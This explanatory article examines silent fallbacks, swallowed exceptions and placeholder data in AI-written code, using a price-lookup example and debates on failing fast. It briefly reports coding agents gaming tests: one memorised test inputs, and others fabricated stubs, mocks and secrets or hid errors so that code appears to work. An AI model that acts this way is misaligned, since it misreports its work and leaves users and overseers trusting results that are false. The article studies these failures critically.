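# Silent fallbacks, placeholder data and swallowed exceptions in AI-written production code

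## What it means for a program to hide its own failure

A masked failure occurs when an operation goes wrong but the program carries on and gives no sign of the problem to whoever uses the result. A loud failure shows itself at once, through a crash, an error message or a result that the program marks as an error. Programmers have written code that masks failures for as long as programming languages have let them intercept errors. The subject has drawn fresh attention because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of production code, the code that customers and businesses depend on. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) starts from practitioners' reports that such AI-written code tends to fail quietly, appearing to work when it no longer does.

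### A price lookup, written twice

Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in a database, and a function called `get_price` fetches the price of one product. In the programming language Python it might look like this:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    row = db.query_one(
        "SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
    return row["price"]
```

The function sends a query to the database, receives the matching row and returns the number in the column "price". If no row matches, `query_one` returns `None`, Python's empty value. A more cautious-looking version does the same job with some error handling around it:

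```python
def get_price(db, product_id):
    try:
        row = db.query_one(
            "SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
        return row["price"]
    except Exception as err:
        logger.warning("Price lookup failed: %s", err)
        return 0
```

The two versions behave identically as long as nothing breaks. Suppose the database server is down. The database library cannot complete the query, so it raises an exception, a signal that stops the normal flow of the program until some code handles it. The first version has no code to handle it, so the exception passes to the function that called `get_price`, say `order_total`, which adds up a shopping basket, and then to the function that called `order_total`, say `checkout`. Programmers call this chain of waiting functions the call stack, and the exception's movement up it propagation. As O'Reilly's *Exception Propagation*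 describes, a handler deals with exceptions from any function called inside its block, directly or indirectly, so `checkout` could catch an error that arose two levels below it. If no function on the stack has a suitable handler, the program stops and prints a traceback, a list of the source lines leading to the error. (A web shop would normally have a handler at the top that shows the customer an error page.) Either way, no order goes through at a wrong price, and an engineer who reads the traceback knows where to start looking for the fault.

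The second version puts the query inside a `try` block. According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, Python runs the lines of the block until one raises an exception, then skips the rest and compares the exception's type with the type named after `except`. If they match, the lines under `except` run and the program continues from there. A handler for `ConnectionError` would catch a lost connection and little else. `Exception`, however, is the parent of nearly every type, so a handler for it would catch almost any error, even one caused by a misspelled variable name inside the block. The documentation advises naming the expected types as specifically as possible and letting unexpected ones propagate.

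The handler then calls `logger.warning`, which writes a line to the log, a running record of events that engineers may or may not read later. Its last line returns 0 as a default, the value a function supplies when it has no value of its own. Defaults are often harmless, as when someone has decided that a blank quantity on an order form means 1. But presumably nobody at the shop decided that a product costs nothing while the server is down. `order_total` does not read the log, so it adds the 0 to the sum, and the shop charges the customer only for the rest of the basket.

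According to the Python documentation, the most common way to use this wildcard is to print or log the exception, then raise it again so that a caller can handle it. In `get_price`, that would mean changing the last line from `return 0` to `raise`. The function would still write the same log entry, but the caller would also receive the exception.

| Situation | Version without a handler | Version that returns 0 |
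|---|---|---|
| The product costs 19.99 | 19.99 | 19.99 |
| The product is free | 0 | 0 |
| The database server is down | Exception (lost connection) | 0 |
| The product does not exist | Exception (no row to read from) | 0 |
| Someone has renamed the price column | Exception (unknown column) | 0 |

Four of the five situations produce the same 0 in the right-hand column, but the 0 is a price in only one of them. Neither `order_total` nor a person looking at the order afterwards can distinguish them. The renamed column is probably the worst case, because it makes every product in the shop free until somebody notices, whereas an outage eventually ends.

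### Stubs and mocks

Programmers rarely want to test a function like this against the real database, so they hand it a stand-in. A stub has the interface of the missing component but not its real function:

```python
class StubDatabase:
    def query_one(self, sql, product_id):
        return {"price": 19.99}
```

*XUnit patterns* (Batchelder, 2007) quotes definitions by Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, that separate stubs from mocks. Stubs give canned answers during a test, such as a price of 19.99 for whatever product the test asks for. Mocks carry expectations about the calls they will receive, so a mock database could make the test fail if `get_price` asked for the wrong product. Fowler also lists fakes, which work but take some shortcut that makes them unsuitable for production. Programmers use these terms more loosely in everyday speech, and "mock data" can mean any invented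 values.

These are all fine inside a test. An ordinary test may reveal little, though, because both versions of `get_price` return 19.99 and pass when run against `StubDatabase`. If the stub ends up in the shop's running program, every product costs 19.99 and the program raises no exception.

### Three families of masked failure

A swallowed exception is one that the code catches and then drops or only logs, so the calling code receives no sign of the failure. In the simplest case, the exception handler contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. If a function that saves a customer's order has such a handler and the save fails, the order is lost and nothing replaces it, but the customer may well see a thank-you page.

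A silent fallback is a substitute value or route that the program uses after a failure without notifying the caller or the user. The `return 0` in `get_price` is a silent fallback, and the same function also swallows an exception. A program can also fall back silently when no exception is raised. For example, `row.get("price", 0)` returns 0 if the row has no price. A fallback can also use another source, such as a saved copy of last month's price list when the database is unavailable. Those prices are harder to catch than a 0 because they look right. If the page shows the customer that the price dates from last month, the program still uses the saved copy but does not hide the failure.

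Placeholder data consists of mock, sample, randomly generated or hardcoded (written into the source code) values used where real data should be. The stray `StubDatabase` is an example. The finished program may run without errors because the failure happened earlier, when somebody tried to connect it to a real source. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave AI agents software to set up that required a package they had no legitimate way of obtaining. Matter counted replacements such as stub modules, hardcoded mocks and invented secrets (passwords or keys) as fabrication.

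### How coding agents work and how models learn to code

In Matter's experiments the failure happened while an agent was working, before any user had run the software. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it judges the task done. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it these tools and writes its instructions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the user's request to the model. If the model responds by requesting a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant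 files, edit them, and run the tests again. In the simplest loops no outside check decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and it hands back something it "believes works".

An error message is the agent's main evidence about its own code, but the agent can make the message go away by fixing the fault or by hiding it. If `get_price` crashes because of a renamed database column, the agent can correct the query, or it can wrap the query in a `try` block and return 0 when it fails. Both edits pass if the only check is that the script runs to the end. A test that expects 19.99 from a real database would fail after the second edit.

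The models go through several rounds of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of existing code, from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, and then fine-tune it on worked examples of requests and solutions. In another round, people score or compare the model's answers, and training shifts it toward the answers they prefer. For code, developers can also base the reward on test results, which requires no human judge. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of the field, describes this as a move from learning from examples to learning from outcomes. In most of the survey's own trial runs, the model wrote 16 attempts at each programming problem. A separate program ran the attempts against test cases, and the results determined the reward that the model was trained to increase. Parris suspects that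 human ratings encourage masked failures, since raters may penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong answer, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

Rewarding an agent for passing tests encourages test gaming, which means passing the tests without doing what their author wanted them to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) instead produced 2,900 lines of code that memorised the test inputs.

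### Masked failures, ordinary bugs and failure truthfulness

A programmer who applies a 20% discount by multiplying the price by 0.2 instead of 0.8 has written an ordinary bug. Every operation completes as written, and nothing in the program indicates that the result is wrong. Someone has to know what the discount should have been to find the mistake.

The zero from `get_price` arose differently. The database library detected the lost connection and raised an exception that carried a type, a message and its location in the code. The handler had all of this information and discarded it, apart from a line in the log. A reader can therefore often spot a masked failure in the source code without knowing the correct price, because a wildcard handler followed by `return 0` is suspicious whatever the function computes. Parris's scanner relies on this, parsing the code to look for such patterns without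 running it. The repair can also be as simple as deleting the handler.

Placeholder data fits this description less neatly. The error message, from a failed download for example, may have appeared only in the transcript of the agent's session, which the program's users never see. The finished program then contains no record of it.

Parris calls the quality that all such programs lack *failure truthfulness*: anyone who sees only the program's output can correctly tell whether its operations worked or failed. This differs from correctness. A function can return the right answer whenever its surroundings work and still misreport every breakdown, while a function that only raises an exception is truthful but useless. Parris illustrates the difference with two functions that save data. The first returns the status "ok" whether or not the save succeeds, though it logs a warning if the save fails.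 The second raises an exception if the data does not arrive. Parris labels the first AI-typical and the second human-typical, but both are illustrations rather than samples from a count. Parris counts the first function as untruthful even though it logs its failure, so the definition evidently depends on the signal that the calling code receives.

Parris derives 15 checks from this definition. Several correspond closely to the price lookup. They cover whether code reports success after a critical operation has failed, swallows exceptions, returns an empty value that could mean either "nothing there" or "something broke", or presents degraded output as fully reliable. The scanner automates 13 of the 15 and leaves two to human reviewers. One of those two, whether an output has a traceable origin, comes closest to covering placeholder data. Leaving it to reviewers seems right, because a hardcoded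 19.99 looks the same in the source text whether it is a legitimate fixed price or an invention.

Parris also grants that not every pattern the scanner flags is a defect, since some programs are designed to carry on after a failure. A shop may sensibly keep selling from a saved price list during an outage, and if `get_price` returned the list's date along with the price, the caller could tell that the price came from a saved list.

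## When a program should stop and when it should carry on

Programmers debated whether a program should stop or carry on after an error long before language models wrote code. Some hold that it should stop at the first error, while others want it to handle the error and keep working, as a shop does when it keeps selling from a saved price list. Textbooks on the second approach offer little support for `get_price`, which returns 0 when the database is down, although someone defending the function could appeal to that approach.

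### Fail fast

Shore (2004) argued in *Fail Fast* that software becomes more robust when it fails "immediately and visibly". The main example is a function that reads the maximum number of connections from a configuration file. If the setting is missing, one version of the function returns 10, while the other raises an exception that names the setting and the file. Suppose a developer mistypes the setting's name during an upgrade. The version that returns 10 seems to work until customers run into slowdowns that nobody can explain, and finding the cause could take days. With the exception, the software stops as soon as the typo is introduced, and the developer can fix it in 30 seconds. Shore made up these durations for the example, but the difference is plausible because the developer is still looking at the typo when the message appears.

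Much of the article is about assertions, which are lines that check a condition and raise an exception if it is false. Shore puts them mainly where one part of a program calls another and relies on ordinary tests for the code inside each function. The exception's message should include what a developer needs to fix the problem. "Result was null" only repeats the condition, whereas a message that names the missing setting and its file may make debugging unnecessary.

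Shore advocates failing fast but also writes that "a crash is never appropriate". The solution is a single handler at the top of the program that reports every exception that reaches it. A desktop program might show an error window with an option to email technical support. A batch-processing program might page an administrator and go on to the next job. Catch-all handlers lower down stop exceptions from reaching the top-level handler, so Shore recommends removing or rewriting them. Failing fast therefore ends the failed operation, but whether to end the whole program is a separate decision.

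*Fail Fast and User Interaction* (Shore, 2005) opens with a complaint from a reader, Dave Kipfer, that software can fail too fast. If a configuration file lacked several settings, the user would find out about each one through a separate failure. The complaint is fair, but a program can avoid this problem by checking all its settings at start-up and listing every missing one in a single error.

### Let it crash

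The strict view goes further in Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone equipment. Armstrong (2003), one of its designers, summarised its approach to errors in slogans such as "Let it crash" and "Do not program defensively". For example, suppose a specification requires a function to translate the command "load" into the code 1 and "store" into 2. A defensive programmer would want to add a line for any other command, such as "jump", but the specification gives no code for "jump", so any number would be invented. The line could only sensibly be an instruction to stop, which Erlang does anyway.

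Such crashes are tolerable because an Erlang program consists of many small, independent processes. A worker process does a job while a supervisor process watches it. When the worker crashes, the supervisor receives a message with the reason and restarts it, along with any other workers that depend on it. If the task still fails, the system can try a simpler one. Armstrong therefore accepts fallbacks, but they come after the system has recorded the failure, and he wants the error log to survive even a system crash.

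In *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, a message to an Erlang mailing list, Armstrong (2003) warned that this philosophy makes no sense without independent processes. An ordinary sequential program has only one process, so once it crashes, nothing is left to fix the error. A lone Python script that leaves its errors to another process therefore just stops. Many web services are closer to Erlang, because a separate program restarts them after a crash.

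### Defensive programming

In the programming handbook *Code Complete*, McConnell traces the name of the tolerant tradition, defensive programming, to defensive driving. A defensive driver assumes that other drivers may do anything and tries not to get hurt even when they are at fault. A defensive function is likewise unharmed by bad data, whoever supplied it.

O'Reilly's *Error-Handling Techniques*, an extract from the handbook, lists ways to handle errors that programmers expect, including returning a neutral value, repeating the previous answer, substituting the closest legal value, logging a warning, returning an error code and shutting down. A programmer could cite this list as precedent for many silent fallbacks. The milder options have sensible uses. A screen that shows the temperature every second can repeat its last reading if one goes missing, and a volume control can treat 104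 as 100.

Whether a program should stop or carry on depends on what it is for. McConnell distinguishes robustness, which means keeping the software running even if its results are sometimes inaccurate, from correctness, which means never returning an inaccurate result, even if that means returning none. *Robustness vs. Correctness*, a reader's notes on McConnell's book, says that robustness tends to matter more for a word processor and correctness for a radiation machine.

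Neither goal justifies hiding the error. According to *Key Points*, the chapter summary on Safari Books Online, defensive techniques make errors easier to find, and how to handle bad input is a high-level design decision. An article on DZone says that defensive programming "is NOT about swallowing errors or hiding bugs". It recommends a barricade, a boundary where the program checks all outside data so that the code behind it can safely use that data. `get_price` also fails by this standard because the handler lets a false price into the part of the program that relies on valid data.

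### Expected errors and broken assumptions

Distinguishing between kinds of error resolves much of the disagreement. Triton DataCenter's guide to error handling in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, separates operational errors from programmer errors. Operational errors happen in correct programs, for example when a server does not answer in time or a user types letters where a number belongs. Programmer errors are bugs, such as a mistyped variable name. Joyent's *Best Practices for Error Handling in Node.js*, which announced the guide, describes this approach as independent of the programming language.

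A programmer error breaks an assumption that the rest of the code relies on. If a query misspells a table name, no handler can supply the right answer, because the mistake is in the query. As the guide points out, a programmer who had code to fix the problem would have used it instead of the broken code.

| Event | Kind of error | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The database does not answer in time | Expected | Try again a few times, then raise an exception |
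| A customer enters "two" as a quantity | Expected | Reject the entry and ask for a number |
| A file that the program creates on first use is missing | Expected | Create the file |
| The price column is missing | Broken assumption | Stop the operation and name the column |
| A query misspells a table name | Broken assumption | Stop the operation and name the table |
| A required setting is missing | Broken assumption | Refuse to start and name the setting |

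The guide recommends crashing the whole server immediately after a programmer error and letting another program restart it. Requests share resources such as database connections, and an unforeseen bug may have left these in a bad state, so carrying on could disrupt other users' requests. Shore's batch program, by contrast, moves on to the next job after any exception, which seems safe only if the jobs are independent.

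A bug in one program can cause an operational error in another. When a server crashes because of a mistyped variable name, its clients lose their connections and have to handle this like any other network failure.

The kind of error also depends on what the programmer meant. If a customer follows an old link to a discontinued product, `get_price` will find no row and the shop should say the product is no longer available. If the product is already in a customer's basket, the missing row suggests that something is wrong with the database. Armstrong recommends two lookup functions, so the code shows which case the programmer had in mind. `fetch` raises an exception if the entry is missing, and `search` returns either the value or an explicit "not found". Python's `row["price"]` and `row.get("price")` offer a similar choice. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one developer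 complained that coding models use the tolerant form for a required configuration entry, print a message and return `False`, when the strict form would have raised an exception that identified the problem.

A wildcard handler treats all these cases alike. In *If you're going to fail, do it fast*, Duffy (2014) describes work on a language in which programs fail as soon as they detect a bug, and estimates that such bugs cause about 90% of the exceptions in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. If that is roughly right, a handler for every exception mostly catches mistakes that only a programmer can fix. MITRE's *CWE-396*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds that the problem grows with the program. The old handler also catches any new type of exception introduced later, without anyone deciding how to treat it.

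Narrowing the handler is not enough. CodeQL's *Generic catch clause*, the documentation for a rule in an automated code checker, criticises a C# function that computes 1 divided by a number and returns 0 after any exception. The corrected version catches division by zero specifically and still returns 0, although 1 divided by 0 has no such answer. (C# returns infinity when a program divides a floating-point number by zero, without raising an exception, so this handler would never run.)

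### Why Amazon distrusts fallbacks

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, is mainly about code that hardly ever runs. It defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result, whereas a retry repeats the operation and failover repeats it on another copy of the service. Gabrielson writes that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. They run only when something else has already broken, and engineers can rarely reproduce those conditions in a test. A bug in a fallback can therefore go unnoticed for months or years and then appear during an outage, when the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. Most fallbacks also have some disadvantage, since otherwise they would be the main method.

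An outage at Amazon around 2001 illustrates the argument. The website had started showing up-to-date shipping speeds, sometimes for 25 or more products on a page, and the database that held them could not keep up. The team put a cache, a store of recent answers, on every web server. If the cache failed, the web server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the entire website went down. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages without shipping speeds.

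The database held the correct speeds, so this fallback returned accurate data. Amazon's objection is therefore broader than the objection to masked failures, because it applies even to substitutes that return the right data. It also casts some doubt on Armstrong's idea of retreating to a simpler task. Armstrong expects simpler tasks to succeed more often because they need simpler software. Querying the database directly was simpler than going through a cache, but the team had added the cache because the database could not keep up with direct queries.

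The evidence comes from one company's experience and one detailed case, and Gabrielson concedes that programs on a single machine can often ignore these problems. For services, Gabrielson recommends making the main route more reliable, letting the caller handle the error, or sending data to the machines before they need it. If a fallback is essential, the article's advice is to run it in production as often as possible. Amazon also monitors how often its services retry and sets alarms for unusual rates, because retries can turn into an untested fallback.

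Retries can also hide failures. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* considers a function that copies a file and quietly restarts failed transfers for about an hour before giving up. The lab calls this exactly the wrong approach in a large layered system, where each layer should define its failure conditions and be free to fail when they occur. Retries also multiply across layers. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one operation can send 27 requests to a server that is already struggling.

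### Conditions for a legitimate fallback

Taken together, these arguments suggest four conditions for a fallback, although none of the authors lists them in this form:

- **Disclosure:** the return value shows the caller that it is a substitute.
- **Validity:** the substitute is good enough for what the caller will do with it.
- **Counting:** the program records each use, and an alarm goes off when uses become frequent.
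- **Testing:** somebody has run the fallback under realistic conditions, preferably as a matter of routine.

Suppose a German shop shows approximate prices in dollars and gets its exchange rates from an outside service:

```python
def get_rate(pair):
    try:
        rate, time = fetch_live_rate(pair)
        saved_rates[pair] = (rate, time)
    except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError):
        count("saved_exchange_rate_used")
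        rate, time = saved_rates[pair]
        if now() - time > timedelta(hours=1):
            raise
    return rate, time
```

The handler catches only lost connections and timeouts, which are expected errors, so a misspelt variable name would still raise an exception. The function returns each rate with its time, so the caller can check the rate's age and the shop can print it next to the price. The program counts each use of a saved rate. To test the fallback, the shop could use saved rates for a small share of its ordinary requests. If the saved rate is more than an hour old, the function re-raises the original exception and the shop shows prices in euros only.

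An hour-old rate is valid for this purpose because the customer wants a rough idea of the price. It may not be valid for a bank converting 10 million euros, where a 0.5% movement is 50,000 euros. The bank could use the same function if its own code checked the timestamp and rejected any rate older than a few seconds.

Suppose a lender requests credit scores from an outside agency, and its function returns 650 when the agency does not answer. Everyone who applies during an outage then passes the score check if the minimum is 620 and fails if it is 680. The caller cannot tell these scores from real ones. Disclosing the substitutions, counting them or testing the handler would not make 650 valid, because the lender needs scores to tell applicants apart and a constant cannot do that.

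The function should raise an exception or return an explicit "no score available" result. The lender can then put the application on hold and try again later, or pass it to an employee. It might also decide to offer small loans without a score. That would still be a fallback, but the lender would have chosen it deliberately and set rules for applicants with unknown scores, instead of treating them as if they had scored 650.

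### When a crash costs more than a gap

The case for defensive code is strongest in programs that process many separate items. Suppose an overnight job imports 100,000 customer records, and record 40,000 contains the date 31 February. Stopping there would leave 60,000 records waiting because of one typing error. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant gave the example of backing up a failing hard drive, where the user doesn't want one damaged file to prevent the rest from being saved. Another agreed, but wanted the function that copies a single file to raise its exception as usual. The calling function, which loops through the files, could then catch it and continue with the next.

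This placement matters because the loop can carry on past a failed file without inventing its contents. The import job could likewise set the bad record aside with the reason and report 99,999 records imported and one rejected. It should also stop if too many records fail. If half of them do, somebody has probably renamed a column, and carrying on would only add more rejections. For some purposes, even one missing record may be too many. A record missing from a search index can wait until morning, but if a payroll run leaves out an employee, someone needs to fix it before payday.

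Software that people use directly gives similar reasons for tolerance. An online shop that cannot load its product recommendations should leave the panel out and keep selling. A word processor should not lose an unsaved letter because the spelling checker has a bug. In both cases the user gets less than usual, and nothing false takes the place of what is missing. (The argument does not carry over to a security check, where carrying on might mean letting an intruder in.)

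After an error, the safest thing a radiation machine can do is usually to switch off its beam, but an aircraft in flight can't safely stop. One participant in the discussion defended elaborate precautions for safety-critical software in aircraft, medicine and cars, arguing that the code may have no caller able to catch an exception. Such software may need a substitute value to keep the machine under control. Disclosing, counting and testing the substitute then matters even more, because someone's life may depend on code that almost never runs.

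### When a machine writes the code and nobody reads every line

Most of this advice predates AI-written code and assumes that a programmer had some reason for each handler. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher, complained that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", and a reply to the post described models that insert fake values so that a function can never fail. If models produce such code faster than people can read it, one might argue that programs should carry on after more kinds of error. Unread code presumably contains more mistakes, and a strict rule about stopping would turn many of them into error pages or outages. The person running the program may also not understand a traceback.

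In the mailing-list message, Armstrong recalls that Erlang's designers expected systems of millions of lines, written by large teams and bound to contain many mistakes. So they kept recovery out of ordinary code. Inexperienced programmers would write functions without it, and the lead programmers would write the small module that handled failures, since that part had to be correct. The arrangement still makes sense if a coding agent replaces the inexperienced programmers. People can read one short supervisor or top-level handler closely, and many mistakes in the generated code will still reach it as exceptions. If every generated function has its own fallback, people would have to read every function to know which results to trust.

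Fallbacks have also become much easier to write. When a programmer worked out each one by hand, its presence was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the failure. A coding agent can add ten in a few seconds, but testing them takes about as much work as before. A participant in the Hacker News discussion made a similar objection to heavily defensive code, saying that it fills up with code paths that have never run and becomes harder to review.

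An agent may also lack the knowledge needed for the decision. Another participant doubted that anyone could always tell from the code alone whether an error should be handled or crash the program, since this often depends on how the whole application works. An agent that has read three files may not know whether `get_price` supplies a product page or a payment. Raising an exception lets the caller choose a fallback that suits its purpose, while returning 0 removes the information it needs to choose. The exception is therefore the better default when the author of a function doesn't know how others will use it, which is probably more often the case for a coding agent than for a programmer who has worked on the application for years. The user can supply the missing knowledge with an explicit instruction, for example that the product page should show last night's prices during an outage. The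 resulting fallback would still have to meet the same four conditions as one written by a person.

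## How a swallowed exception turns into a wrong result

The 0 that `get_price` returns during an outage causes harm only when other code uses it. Suppose a customer buys a $40 lamp and a $15 bulb, and the database connection drops while `get_price` is looking up the lamp's price.

1. The query fails, and the broad handler in `get_price` catches the `ConnectionError`, logs a warning and returns 0.
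2. `order_total` receives the 0. It is a number, as a price should be, and the shop does give some products away, so a check for negative prices or for the wrong type of data would let it through.
3. `order_total` adds 0 and 15. `checkout` charges the customer $15 and stores an order for a lamp at $0.

The connection may come back a second later, but the stored order stays wrong. The evening's sales report and the year's accounts will include a lamp sold for nothing, and anyone who recalculates the total from the stored orders will get the same wrong figure.

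Programmers call the ambiguity in step 2 the semipredicate problem, in which a function signals failure with a value that could also be a real answer. A division function that returns 0 when the divisor is 0 has the same fault, because 0 divided by 5 is also 0. Any other number would be just as ambiguous, since every number is the answer to some division. A function that returns a price could signal failure with −1, which wouldn't be a normal price, but every caller would have to check for it, and any caller that didn't would subtract a dollar from the bill. The C coding standard of the SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, rates the risk from such signals as low, but warns of worse consequences if programmers forget the check or get it wrong.

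The effect of a false 0 depends on the calculation. A sum comes out too low, a product becomes 0, and a search for the cheapest lamp lists the one with the false price first. In a comparison, a false 0 can give a user the wrong permissions. MITRE's *CWE-455*, another entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a Perl script that gives administrator powers to the user with ID 0. If a database timeout prevents the script from reading the ID, the variable stays unset, and Perl treats it as 0 in a numerical comparison. An ordinary user can then act as administrator, even though the script contains no exception handler.

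An empty value sometimes fails more visibly. If `get_price` returned `None`, Python would raise an exception when `order_total` added it to 15. The traceback would point to the addition rather than the database, but the order would stop. JavaScript treats `null` as 0 in the same addition, so the result would be 15 and the order would continue.

### Fifty free orders a day

In a hypothetical example, a shop takes 10,000 orders a day, each for one product, at a mean price of $40. If 0.5% of price lookups fail and return 0, the shop gives away 50 orders and loses $2,000 a day. The mean price falls only to $39.80, so an alert set for a 5% drop, to $38, does not go off.

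Each failed lookup replaces an average price with 0, so the mean falls by the percentage of lookups that fail. If a share *p* of lookups fail, the new mean is $40 × (1 − *p*), and the alert goes off only once 5% of lookups fail.

| Lookups that fail | Free orders a day | Loss a day | Mean price | 5% alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | $2,000 | $39.80 | No |
| 2% | 200 | $8,000 | $39.20 | No |
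| 4% | 400 | $16,000 | $38.40 | No |
| 6% | 600 | $24,000 | $37.60 | Yes |

A more sensitive alert would not help much. If the standard deviation of order prices is $30, the daily mean varies by about $0.30 by chance (30 divided by the square root of 10,000), which is more than the $0.20 drop. Averaging over 30 days reduces the chance variation to about $0.05, which makes the drop visible if the shop has not changed its prices or products in the meantime, but by then the shop has lost $60,000.

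If `get_price` raises an exception instead, the same 50 customers see an error page, and the shop's engineers see 50 errors instead of the usual one or none. If the failures were evenly spread, an alarm set at 10 errors a day would go off about five hours into the day, and each error would come with a traceback pointing to the query. If all 50 customers gave up, the shop would lose the same $2,000 in sales but keep the goods. If the failures are brief and independent, a second attempt succeeds 99.5% of the time. Some customers will still leave, which is a reason to want a fallback, but not one that gives the goods away.

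A daily count of orders at $0 would also reveal the fault, but only if somebody had set one up. The count would stay at zero if the handler returned $40 instead of 0. Customers would then pay $40 for a $5 cable or a $300 monitor, and if the failures hit products at random, the mean price would barely change.

### A catalogue of coding forms

Programs can hide a failure in several other ways. The starter prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* forbids broad `try`/`catch` blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", which are substitute values that look like successful results. The following eight forms cover most of what programmers complain about, and real code often combines them.

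An empty catch block catches the exception and does nothing with it. In GitHub's *Poor error handling*, the documentation for another CodeQL rule, a program tries to give up its special privileges on the computer. A Python version might be:

```python
try:
    drop_privileges()
except PrivilegeDropFailed:
    pass
```

If the attempt to drop privileges fails, the program keeps them all. The handler already names a specific type of exception, so narrowing it further would not help. GitHub considers an empty block in C# to be usually a mistake or bad practice. The Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) makes a limited allowance for ignoring errors while closing files or network connections, if those errors do not affect what the program does afterwards.

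A catch-all with a log line leaves some evidence but otherwise has the same effect:

```python
try:
    tax = tax_rate(country) * total
except Exception as err:
    logger.warning("Tax lookup failed: %s", err)
    tax = 0
```

The customer receives an invoice without tax. Zero is a real tax rate for some goods, so the invoice looks normal.

A default for a dictionary key that must exist needs no handler. (A Python dictionary stores values under names, called keys.)

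```python
product = {"name": "Lamp", "weight_kg": 2.4}
weight = product.get("weight", 0)
```

The program looks up `weight`, but the key is `weight_kg`, so `get` returns 0 and the shop charges postage based on a weight of 0. No exception occurs, so nothing is logged. With `product["weight"]`, Python would have raised a `KeyError` with the missing key in its message.

Redundant attribute checks do something similar for objects, which hold their data in named attributes:

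```python
if hasattr(order, "discount"):
    total -= order.discount
```

If every order has a `discount` attribute, checking for it is useless at first. If somebody later renames the attribute to `rebate` and misses the check, the condition becomes false for every order, and all customers pay full price. The check also misleads readers, who will reasonably assume that some orders lack the attribute. `getattr(order, "discount", 0)` has the same faults in a single line.

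Returning `None` for both "absent" and "failed" leaves the caller to guess which one happened:

```python
try:
    return db.find_customer(email)
except Exception:
    return None
```

If `find_customer` returns `None` both when its handler catches an exception and when no customer exists, a sign-up page will treat an existing customer as new during an outage and may create a second account. One of Parris's checks covers this pattern. Returning `None` for a customer who does not exist is reasonable, so the fix is to remove the exception handler so that `None` only means no customer was found.

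Reporting status "ok" after a failed write is the pattern in Parris's example of the two saving functions:

```python
try:
    db.insert("orders", order)
except Exception:
    logger.warning("Insert failed")
return {"status": "ok"}
```

The shop then empties the basket and emails a confirmation for an order that does not exist. An error would have let the calling code keep the basket and try again. Parris warns that in systems with many services, a false success can also corrupt data pipelines and caches further along. In Parris's corrected version, the function also raises an exception if the save returns an empty result, in case the database library reports failure without raising one itself.

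Raising an error and catching it at once looks almost like a joke, but The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code from its readers, published an AI-written example that did this for each missing field:

```python
try:
    raise ValueError("Missing title")
except ValueError:
    pass
```

The code logs the missing field just before this block, but the exception itself has no effect. The Daily WTF suggests that the developer had asked a language model to raise an error if a field was missing, which the code literally does. This is one anecdote, and the suggested cause is a guess. The company never merged the code, and it dismissed the developer after a few weeks.

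A start-up routine that continues without its configuration turns a brief failure into a lasting one:

```python
try:
    policy = load_policy()
except Exception:
    policy = None
```

Later code might check a request with `if policy and policy.forbids(request)`. With no policy loaded, that condition is never true, so the program forbids nothing. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business, describes a case with the same outcome. The affected server lets AI assistants run commands on a customer's AWS account, and customers can set a policy that blocks some commands. If the server could not load its policy data at start-up, it kept running and skipped the check until somebody restarted it. This affected customers who had set a policy but had not switched on the server's fail-closed modes. The account's ordinary permissions still applied. The bulletin gives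 no indication that a language model wrote the code.

When a price lookup fails, one order is wrong and the next may be fine. But a server that loses its connection for a few seconds at start-up can run without its policy for months. MITRE notes that people seldom report such start-up faults and that published examples are hard to find.

### Why a catch-all handler hides unrelated mistakes

Whoever wrote the handler in `get_price` was presumably thinking of a lost connection. Python, however, also uses exceptions to report many programming mistakes. It looks up most names only when it runs the line, so a misspelled function name causes an exception in the running program, just as a missing file does. Zadka, in *Idioms and Anti-Idioms in Python*, an older guide from the Python documentation, gives this example:

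```python
try:
    foo = opne("file")
except:
    sys.exit("could not open file!")
```

The programmer has typed `opne` instead of `open`. Python raises a `NameError`, the handler catches it, and the program stops with an error message about a file problem. The user may check whether the file exists and has the right permissions, although the program never tried to open it. If the handler caught only `IOError`, the exception type for file problems, Python would print a traceback with the misspelled name.

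Zadka's program at least stops. `get_price` would carry on after a similar mistake, as these three misspellings show:

| Code in the `try` block | Exception | Text after "Price lookup failed:" in the log |
|---|---|---|
| `row["pirce"]` | `KeyError` | `'pirce'` |
| `prodct_id` | `NameError` | `name 'prodct_id' is not defined` |
| `db.query_oen` | `AttributeError` | `'Database' object has no attribute 'query_oen'` |

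Like the renamed column, each of these mistakes makes every product free. A simple test that expects 19.99 would catch all three. It might well miss a mistake in code that runs only for some products:

```python
if row["on_sale"]:
    return row["price"] * (1 - row["discuont"])
```

If no test includes a product on sale, all the tests pass, but in production the shop charges nothing for these products. If they make up 0.5% of orders, the shop gives away 50 orders a day, as it did with the failing connection, and logs the same "Price lookup failed" message.

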